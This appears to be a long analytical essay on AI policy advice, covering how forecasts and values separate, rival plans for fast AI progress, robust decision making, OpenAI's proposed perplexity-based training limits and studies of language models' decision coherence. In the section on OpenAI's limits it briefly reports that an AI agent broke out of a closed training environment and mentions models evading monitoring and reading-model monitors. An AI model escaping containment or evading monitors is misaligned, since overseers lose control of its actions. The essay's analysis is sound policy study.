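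Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Whether prediction and judgment are complements or substitutes depends on how hard the judgment is. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment takes time and that delay reduces the payoff. With the numbers above, if thinking through one case reduces the minister's final gain by 20%, it isn't worth doing even after a perfect forecast, so the forecast is useless. If the loss is 10%, the minister will think through only the case that the forecaster predicts, and the forecast is worth 0.65. The forecast's value peaks at about 0.94, when the loss is about 6%, and then falls to 0.75 as the loss shrinks to zero. In that last range, prediction and judgment are substitutes, because a minister who can quickly work out what to do in both cases has less need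 to know which one will happen.

Prediction can also replace human judgment when someone has worked out the payoffs in advance and built them into a machine. Self-driving cars are possible, on this account, because engineers can describe what a car should do in each situation once it has predicted what is around it. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take over common situations, because people have learned the best response to them. Better prediction would then give people more to do in rarer situations, where a forecast is available but nobody has yet decided how to act on it. A licensing decision is one of these rarer situations, so if Agrawal and colleagues are right, cheap and accurate AI forecasts should make it more worthwhile for the minister to think hard about values.

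The model has limits as an account of political values. It has a single decision-maker, whose payoffs already exist and can be discovered, while a minister acts for millions of people who want different things. Its payoffs also combine a causal forecast of how much harm a licence would prevent with a judgment of how much that harm matters. Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that AI could not infer what people value, which looks less safe now that a language model can read all of a minister's public statements and guess at the minister's priorities. But even a correct guess would not show that those priorities are good ones.

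### Two plans for fast AI progress

Real advisers rarely publish the weights they give to different values. One way to look for those weights is to compare people who expect much the same from AI but recommend different things. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasts have since added to the group's credibility. Both forecast that AI would match and then far surpass people within a few years.

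Aschenbrenner (2024) wanted the United States to be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He called for much tighter security at AI companies to stop China from stealing their work, and expected the government to start its own project by 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence". In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States should use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons. He now runs a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

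In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that by May 2026 most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true, gained support or were on track. Governments had not acted on most of its political proposals, or had done the opposite, for example by loosening export controls on chips. Neither the success of the predictions nor the governments' response shows whether the proposals were good.

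AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* was a forecast. The group published its main plan in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, which introduces "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban rapid, automated AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could race faster than before. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

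One side wants to win the race and the other wants to call it off, and much of their disagreement is about further forecasts, starting with how China would behave. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He expects that once both governments take superintelligence seriously, each will fear that falling a few months behind means permanent defeat, and either could break the treaty by racing ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's view that China could plausibly agree, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The plan estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

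The two sides are closer on the chance of a deal than their recommendations suggest. Aschenbrenner calls the odds of a good enough treaty "slim", and Plan A puts the chance of something like its own proposal at only 5% to 20%. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that two AI forecasters gave chances of 1% and 2.2% on a narrower question, about a treaty to slow AI that relied on cryptographic checks of data centres. An adviser can sensibly recommend an unlikely plan if the alternatives are bad enough, and Kokotajlo believes they are. He thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, and puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

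That belief depends on a forecast about alignment. Aschenbrenner describes the control of superhuman AI as "a solvable problem", though he says failure could be catastrophic, and suggests that the United States might have to slow down for about six months at a critical point. Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year, and doubts that human researchers could finish it in ten years without help from AI. A country with a two-year lead can delay for six months and stay ahead without anyone else's agreement, but it can't do that for ten years. This forecast could explain much of the difference between the two plans.

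Kokotajlo comes close to confirming this in the interview. He says that if he became convinced that deals could last for decades, that would be a strong argument for a much longer halt. He would want something faster if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world. It is much easier to separate an adviser's forecasts from their values when they say, as he does here, which beliefs would change their recommendation.

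### The values that remain

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree more about values than about plans. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can). The sentence is a forecast, but its force comes from how much he values liberty. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and wants a world where very different values can flourish. Kokotajlo also fears that a few people will gain permanent power, and his plan is meant to keep any company or country from monopolizing AI.

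Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo seem to differ most over whose power to fear. Aschenbrenner sees American leadership as the protection against dictatorship. Kokotajlo also worries about armies of AI systems under the control of "a few CEOs, or maybe one president", and would rather have capable AI spread across several countries, including China. They may have different values or different forecasts of what American leaders would do with such power, and their statements don't show which. People's values may also make some forecasts easier for them to believe. For example, someone who dreads Chinese dominance has a motive to think that China would cheat.

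A clearer conflict of values came up in the replies to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One reader, who thinks human extinction is almost certain if the leading companies carry on as they are, wanted to punish researchers for sharing new discoveries about AI. A co-author of the plan accepted that this would have some benefits, but predicted that it would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers. The co-author also said that restricting speech is generally bad in itself.

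Values also affect how long a delay should last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander points out that waiting lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. He concludes that the right delay is decades at most. But people who agree on every probability could still want delays of very different lengths, depending on whose lives they count. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose, unrealistically, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. Someone who cares only about people alive today should then accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations should accept it for a far smaller reduction.

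### Agreement between people with different forecasts

People with very different forecasts can also recommend the same things. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team traces its biggest disagreement with them to its own forecast that AI will start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience would hold such a loop back.

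In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The *AI 2027* camp's median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all of them wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire enough experts to follow the technology. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, opposed giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and thought that a rapid, secret jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

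Most of these measures are useful whether progress is fast or slow, and most cost little compared with stopping a training run. The list includes no licence, limit on computing power or treaty with China, where a mistaken forecast would do more harm. The minister could therefore require independent audits without first deciding which camp is right, but could not do the same with licensing. The agreement also leaves the deeper dispute open. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential once AI becomes strongly superhuman, because it expects other means of control to fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other means more.

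### Letting AI forecast and the user choose

If forecasts and values are separate, an AI adviser could supply only the forecasts. In the post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposes that an AI asked how to vote in a presidential election should describe what the world might look like under Vance and under Newsom rather than name a candidate. It should then discuss with the user which world would be better. If a user asks whether to marry someone, the AI might give an 85% chance of divorce within five years and leave the decision to the user.

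There is a good case for this. AI companies train their models to avoid opinions on controversial subjects because customers resent political bias, but people often need the most help with those subjects. Alexander sees forecasting as a middle ground between fact and opinion, since a company can defend its method by showing how well the method predicts events. A further reason in politics is that voters can remove a minister whose priorities they dislike, but not an AI model.

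The objection is that an adviser cannot describe the results of a choice without deciding which results matter. Alexander suggests that expecting a recession under one president and a boom under the other might settle a voter's choice. But an AI that opened with the economy would be steering voters who care more about abortion or war. Similarly, with a 40% chance of fast progress, the minister's adviser could truthfully say that a licence would prevent four-fifths of the harm if AI advances quickly. The adviser could also truthfully say that the licence will probably be unnecessary and will hold back useful products. A minister might well choose differently after hearing only one of these statements.

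Longer descriptions don't remove the problem. The table's 100 units of harm might include deaths, fraud and lost jobs, and someone had to weigh them against one another to get a single number. If the adviser lists them separately, someone still has to decide what to include, how many years to cover and whether to count people abroad. An adviser with good forecasting scores can still make a slanted selection. Alexander recognises that companies, governments or training data could bias AI forecasters, and suggests trusting the ones that win money from the others on prediction markets. This could expose an AI that gives bad probabilities, but not one that leaves out something important.

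An adviser can at least make the values easier to see. The minister could name the results that matter before hearing any forecasts, and the adviser could then state the weights at which the recommendation would change. In this case, the adviser would say that the licence is the better choice unless a unit of harm counts for less than about 56% of a unit of forgone benefit. The minister can then dispute the 56% threshold or the adviser's definition of a unit.

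If the AI leaves the choice to users, they also have to work out the payoffs, and they may not do it. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a minister who has a perfect forecast but has not worked out the payoffs stays with the default. Busy people will be tempted to ask the AI for an answer instead, and in Alexander's account of Plan A, AI advisers would recommend policies and persuade the public that those policies will go well. Such advisers would need good values as well as good forecasts.

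## Choosing a course when forecasts are uncertain

A minister who has decided which results matter most may still have advisers who disagree about how likely those results are. Suppose one good forecaster puts the chance of fast AI progress at 20% and another puts it at 50%. The minister could try to find out which forecaster is right, or look for an option that makes sense at both figures.

### Starting from the plan

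Governments often ask analysts for a best estimate of the future and then choose the policy that suits it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND (2013) call this "predict-then-act". They accept that it works well when predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, they argue, it encourages gridlock, because people fight over the projections instead of the policy, or overconfidence in a policy that fails if the future turns out differently.

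They developed robust decision making for cases of "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to results. A robust option does tolerably well in many different futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The process has four steps:

1. Decision-makers and other participants set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
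2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions in which the plan fails.
4. They weigh possible remedies against their drawbacks, and the decision-makers either settle on a plan or go back to the first step with a better one.

The computing serves "not to make better predictions", as Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, puts it, but to reach better decisions.

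RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 long-range plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above its original best estimate, and about 120 failed. The high costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

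One small change removed most of the failures, leaving about 30. The agency would keep the plan's early steps, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and take further action if the gap passed a preset limit. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and storage early, which reduced the failures to 25.

The fall from 120 failures to 30 shows how a plan with a built-in response can cope with futures that nobody has been able to rank by likelihood. But these failures occurred in a computer model, and RAND was describing its own method. The figures are also counts of cases, not probabilities, so they don't mean that the real risk fell by three-quarters.

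Analysts can also use the method to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer a different option. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a wide range of values for both. According to Lempert and colleagues, assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

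The doubtful assumption was about Congress, so better forecasts of terrorism alone would not have exposed this problem. Congress renewed the guarantee, but that doesn't prove RAND's analysis persuaded it.

### Different forecasts, same advice

The minister can do a small version of this analysis by hand. The options are a licence now, no rule, and the trigger option, a prepared licence that takes effect only if a set warning sign appears. With *p* as the chance of fast progress, the expected losses are:

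| Option | Expected loss | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% | If *p* is 50% | If *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence now | 30 − 10*p* | 29.5 | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| No rule | 100*p* | 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Trigger | 8 + 27*p* | 9.4 | 13.4 | 21.5 | 29.6 |

The trigger option is better than no rule when *p* is above 8/73 (about 11%), and better than a licence now when *p* is below 22/37 (about 59%). The forecasters who say 20% and 50% should therefore both recommend the trigger option. If the minister had only the original two options, where the threshold for action is 27%, they would give opposite advice.

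A minister who doesn't trust any of the probabilities can compare the options by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best choice in hindsight. If progress is fast, the best choice is a licence now, with a loss of 20; if it is slow, the best choice is no rule, with a loss of 0.

| Option | Regret if progress is fast | Regret if progress is slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence now | 0 | 30 | 30 |
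| No rule | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Trigger | 15 | 8 | 15 |

Under the "minimax regret" rule, a minister would choose the trigger, the option with the smallest maximum regret. The more cautious max-min rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst losses are 30 for a licence now, 35 for the trigger and 100 for no rule, so a minister following max-min would require a licence now. Compared with the trigger, this reduces the worst loss by only 5 units but increases the loss by 22 units if progress is slow. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, describes max-min choices as often too conservative for this sort of reason.

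Decision-makers can assign probabilities to some uncertainties and not to others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each climate-economy model but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across 100 combinations of model structures and parameter values. The minister could similarly use forecasts of AI capabilities over the next year, where forecasters have a record, and compare each policy's regret under different theories of how companies would respond to a licence. A robust policy can be a strong one. As the paper's title indicates, robustness favoured faster cuts in emissions.

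### Where accuracy still matters

The minister's best choice changes at 11% and again at 59%, so accuracy matters most when forecasts fall on both sides of one of those thresholds. Forecasters who say 15% and 55% should agree about the choice, while forecasters who say 5% and 15% should disagree, even though their forecasts are much closer together.

A mistake close to either limit does little harm, because the two best options are almost equally good there. For each percentage point by which the true chance exceeds 11%, making no rule loses 0.73 units more than the trigger option. For each point above 59%, the trigger option loses 0.37 units more than a licence now. If an adviser says 5% and the true chance is 40%, the minister loses 21 units by making no rule. If an adviser says 50% and the true chance is 90%, the minister loses 11 units by choosing the trigger option. With these figures,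 an adviser who tends to underestimate AI progress, as both experts and superforecasters have, is more dangerous than one who tends to overestimate it.

The main objection to this reasoning is that someone chose the losses and the list of futures, and a different choice can change the answer. Here are three reasonable changes to the example, made one at a time.

| Change | Trigger option is best when *p* is between |
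|---|---|
| None | 11% and 59% |
| The warning sign has an even chance of coming too late, which would raise the loss under fast progress from 35 to 80 | 16% and 37% |
| A minister who makes no rule now can still pass one later, which limits the loss to 70 if progress is fast | 19% and 59% |
| Parliament can easily repeal a licence, so that a needless one loses 10 instead of 30 | 11% and 12% |

If the warning sign is unreliable, the forecasters who say 20% and 50% no longer agree on what to do, because the one who says 50% should now recommend a licence. If a licence is easy to repeal, the trigger option is rarely the best.

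Minimax regret is even more sensitive to which futures are listed, because it ignores how likely each one is. If the minister lists "fast progress with a late warning" as a separate future, the trigger option's maximum regret rises from 15 to 60. The licence then becomes the choice under this rule, even if a late warning is very unlikely.

An option that the minister would never take can also change how the others compare on maximum regret. The emergency shutdown of all frontier training, with a loss of 5 if progress is fast and 60 if it is slow, has a maximum regret of 60. Adding it to the original list lowers the best possible loss under fast progress from 20 to 5. This doubles the trigger option's maximum regret to 30, the same as for a licence now, even though the losses from both options are unchanged. Expected loss avoids this defect because its comparison of two options never depends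 on a third, but it requires a probability of fast progress.

The objection is sound, but it applies at least as much to predict-then-act, as the two agencies' assumption about Congress shows. Trying several lists shows which assumptions matter and which forecasts are worth having. If the chance of fast progress is 40%, the trigger option is better than a licence now as long as the chance of a late warning is below 40%. A minister whose forecasters all give between 20% and 50% for fast progress would therefore do better to ask them how likely a late warning is than to have them refine that estimate.

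### Robust thinking in AI policy

RAND has recently applied similar reasoning to national AI strategy, though without the computer model. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes four futures in which advanced AI brings large benefits but also causes varying amounts of damage through accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson recommends investing in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from this damage. Resilience mainly protects profits and competitive positions if the damage is mild, but it may determine whether a government can still function if the damage spreads through infrastructure and supply chains.

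Jackson argues that a country that develops advanced AI second but suffers less damage could end up better off than the first, because the benefit left after the damage is what counts. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of which country will be first.

Jackson's choice of futures favors resilience, however. All four lie between radical abundance and cataclysm, where the ability to recover is most useful. Someone who thinks people could permanently lose control of AI would add a future in which recovery is impossible, and resilience would do much worse there. Jackson also holds the benefits of AI roughly constant, so the four futures don't test the strategy against a world in which those benefits are smaller than expected.

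*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments more generally to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than treat them as single figures to optimise around. It recommends asking how forecasts would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. It also reports that planning for the harder futures often produces tools that work well in the easier ones. This is plausible for hiring experts who can test AI models, but less true of a licensing requirement, which is most useful if progress is fast and most burdensome if it is slow.

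### Waiting and reversibility

The example with easy repeal shows why a minister should ask how hard each choice would be to undo. If a needless licence causes a loss of only 10 units because parliament can quickly remove it, a licence now is the best option whenever the chance of fast progress is above 12%. In practice, repeal may be slow, and some companies may come to like a licence that keeps out competitors. Some harms are also irreversible. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous model's files once thieves have copied them. Uncertainty is a reason to act early when the harm would be permanent but the rule could be repealed, and a reason to hold back when the rule would be permanent but the harm could be undone.

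Waiting is valuable only if the minister will learn something useful and can still act on it. In the example where the minister makes no rule now but can pass one later, fast progress causes a loss of 70 because writing the law takes time. Preparing the licence in advance reduces that loss to 35 but causes a loss of 8 if progress is slow. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 19%.

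*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes a political version of this argument. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI development in the near future, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one by then. Leicht prefers "pacing" to a pause. Under pacing, development would speed up when security and institutions could cope and slow down when they couldn't. But Leicht concedes that no one yet knows what this would mean in practice.

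### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI proposed a trigger of this kind in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity, usually called the loss, is the model's average penalty under the logarithmic score when it assigns a probability to each next piece of text. The loss is therefore a forecasting score in which the events are pieces of text, and lower is better. Companies measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

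Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) reproduces the main passage. Companies would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

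This plan is attractive because companies could agree to it without agreeing on a forecast. The restriction begins at a measured level instead of on a date, so a company that expects the limit to matter in six months and one that expects it to matter in ten years can both sign.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a post, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Until someone fills these gaps, the proposal is a basis for negotiating a commitment, but its terms aren't specific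 enough for a company to break.

OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and that OpenAI says the halt came "at a real competitive cost". The episode suggests that a company can stop by itself for a while, but that losing ground to competitors might make it hesitate to do so again.

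Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Like a human forecaster, a model can predict better than another and still be worse at other tasks.

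OpenAI's own data support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of that progress, so in the minister's example the warning would come too late.

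Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model, so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The water agency had no obvious reason to misreport the gap between supply and demand, but an AI company close to a limit would gain from appearing further away. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, a commenter agreed that cheating would be easy. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but accepted that a company could do it on purpose.

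Even honestly reported numbers are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, so each piece is easier to predict and Anthropic would look closer to any fixed limit. People at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this would not be difficult.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. To spot this problem, an adviser would need a causal forecast of how companies would respond to the limit, and an accurate forecast of when they would reach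 it would not help.

Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Letting any one of these measures trigger the limit would make a late warning less likely but false alarms more likely, and false alarms would add to the loss if progress was slow.

The same commenter also pointed out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, a problem that more measures would not solve. The minister's trigger needs only a sign of when to start the licence, while OpenAI's limit also needs a sign of when to lift the restriction. If companies can never reach the milestone for lifting it, the limit amounts to a permanent ban, but if the milestone is too easy, they will pass it without being much safer.

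### Whether language models act on their own probabilities

Given the probabilities and the losses, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is simple arithmetic. An AI adviser could still err by stating one probability and recommending an option that makes sense only at a different one. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested for this error.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models had to decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, work out which player in a party game was secretly the werewolf, and predict the results of social science experiments. The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

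Twelve of the decisions came from four problems, each presented in three versions. In one version of one problem, the model's instructions were to act if the probability was above 33.3%. In another, a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that would gain two points or lose one. Someone who wanted the best average result would use the same probability threshold in all three.

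The researchers then tried to use a single hidden number, a model's apparent degree of belief, to explain all of its answers about a case. They estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

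Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted at close to the probability the instructions implied, and wording had little effect on its decisions. Weaker models' decisions were only loosely related to their apparent beliefs and depended more on wording. These models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet.

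The stated probability can depend on chance. Smolin and Wilder had two less capable models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and then give probabilities. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to produce. A minister who uses an AI adviser should therefore ask more than once, especially if the first answer is close to a point where the advice would change.

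Small models did much worse in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). Small models matter because some organisations can't send confidential data to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own computers. A ministry could easily be one of them. Yamin and colleagues tested six models with about 2 billion to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then they added how bad each kind of mistake would be, in eight different wordings, and asked for a probability and a decision.

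In one case, a student had failed every course in the first year. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to support a student who then dropped out would cost 1,000, so a model should recommend support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1%. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step reduced this to 5–8% for three of the six models, but the rate was still at least 15% for the other three.

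The models also changed their probabilities when they were given the costs, even with the same evidence. For direct answers, the shift was 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. A 20-point shift would matter a great deal to a minister whose adviser started at 15%, but not to one whose adviser started at 35%, because the trigger option is best at both 15% and 55%.

Training helped with both problems. Yamin and colleagues trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. With step-by-step reasoning, three of the models then made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. They did worse when the costs were in a form not used in training. Both studies measure consistency, so a model could score perfectly while acting on very inaccurate probabilities. They also cover only yes-or-no decisions with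 given costs, which are much easier than advising on a licence.

At a panel in June, reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem said she wanted predictive tools to "take me up to the point of decision", with a human responsible from there on. The results for strong models weaken one argument for this division, that AI can't turn probabilities into sensible choices. They don't affect the argument that a person should answer for the decision, and someone still has to judge how bad each possible outcome would be.

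Small models often fail to identify when the costs needed for a decision are missing. In half of the cases in a further test, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs and added an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes the support would take. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, only 11% to 43% of the time. After training, five of the six models were right at least 93% of the time. If a ministry asks an untrained small model whether to license frontier training, without saying how bad a needless licence would be, it may well get a confident recommendation instead of a request for that information.

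## How much a forecasting record should raise trust in an adviser

A minister choosing between advisers can compare their forecasting records, but not their records of framing problems or finding options, because nobody keeps those. A good forecasting record may still be a sign of these other skills. If people forecast well because they are clever, careful and open-minded, the same qualities should help them with the rest of the job. Researchers have looked for this link in laboratory tasks and in business, but not yet in AI governance.

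### How superforecasters did on other tests of judgment

In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the leaders of the Good Judgment Project gave two online surveys, six months apart, to their own superforecasters and two comparison groups. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 "regular" forecasters and 92 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. The regular forecasters had competed in the same tournaments but had been less accurate, had worked alone and had received no training in probability. The undergraduates had never forecast.

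The surveys tested three qualities that psychologists look for when they cannot check a judgment against the facts. These are consistency (judging similar cases alike), discrimination (judging different cases differently), and coherence (following the rules of logic and probability). "Discrimination" has a stricter meaning in forecast scoring.

To test consistency and discrimination, the researchers asked people to imagine reading an intelligence report that said, for example, that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal. Participants wrote down the probability they thought the phrase meant, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. The groups did not differ in consistency, which meant giving "likely" the same number whether the subject was a shoal or a North Korean rocket. But superforecasters gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged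 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also discriminated more, putting more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Both results could come from years of practice at turning words into numbers.

The coherence tasks had right answers. These are the shares of each group that found them:

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
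|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the two records that would help identify who sent a message | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turn down a medical test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solve probability problems (average of five) | 51% | 25% | 19% |

One of the probability problems describes a breast cancer screening test given to a group of women, 1% of whom have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has just under an 8% chance of having cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with the disease. 40% of superforecasters came within a percentage point of this answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters who got it wrong had errors about as large as those of others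 who got it wrong. Superforecasters did better as a group because more of them knew or applied Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The task closest to strategic advice involves a useless medical test. A doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and could order a scan, but that disease will remain the most likely and the treatment will be the same whatever the scan shows. Ordering the scan is the same mistake as paying for a forecast of AI progress when every possible answer would favour a licence. Superforecasters avoided the mistake far more often than undergraduates did, but their lead over regular forecasters was small enough to be due to chance.

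Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into one score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect relation. To estimate what the correlations would be if the tasks had measured judgment without error, they divided each figure by the square root of the combined score's reliability. This gave 0.73 and over 0.8, which led them to suggest that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed.

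The corrected figures are probably too high. Correcting 0.46 to 0.73 implies a reliability of only about 0.4, so the tasks had little in common. The correction treats all the variation they did not share as noise, but some of it may reflect separate skills. The three qualities had an average correlation of only 0.20. Even the uncorrected figures come from comparing an elite with a group that included many students in their teens and early twenties. A minister's shortlist will contain experienced, well-educated people, and among them a forecasting record will be a weaker guide to who reasons well.

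Neither survey required people to define the problem, devise a policy, predict its effects, or weigh one group's losses against another's. The medical questions involved a choice under uncertainty, but they supplied the options and probabilities. The study is good evidence that superforecasters reason better about probability than most people, but it does not show whether they would notice that a minister was asking the wrong question.

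### Stock analysts, who publish both forecasts and advice

Brokerage analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy or sell the shares, so researchers can score the same person on both. Loh and Mian (2006), in *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, compared each analyst's errors with those of other analysts following the same company, then calculated what an investor would have earned by following the analyst's recommendations. After adjusting for factors such as risk, they found that the recommendations of the most accurate fifth of analysts earned 1.27% a month more than those of the least accurate fifth, or about 16% a year.

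A 2003 draft of the paper covers 1,858 analysts and 56,113 recommendations from the late 1990s. The most accurate third of analysts beat shares in companies of similar size by 7.7% a year, while the least accurate third trailed them by 3%.

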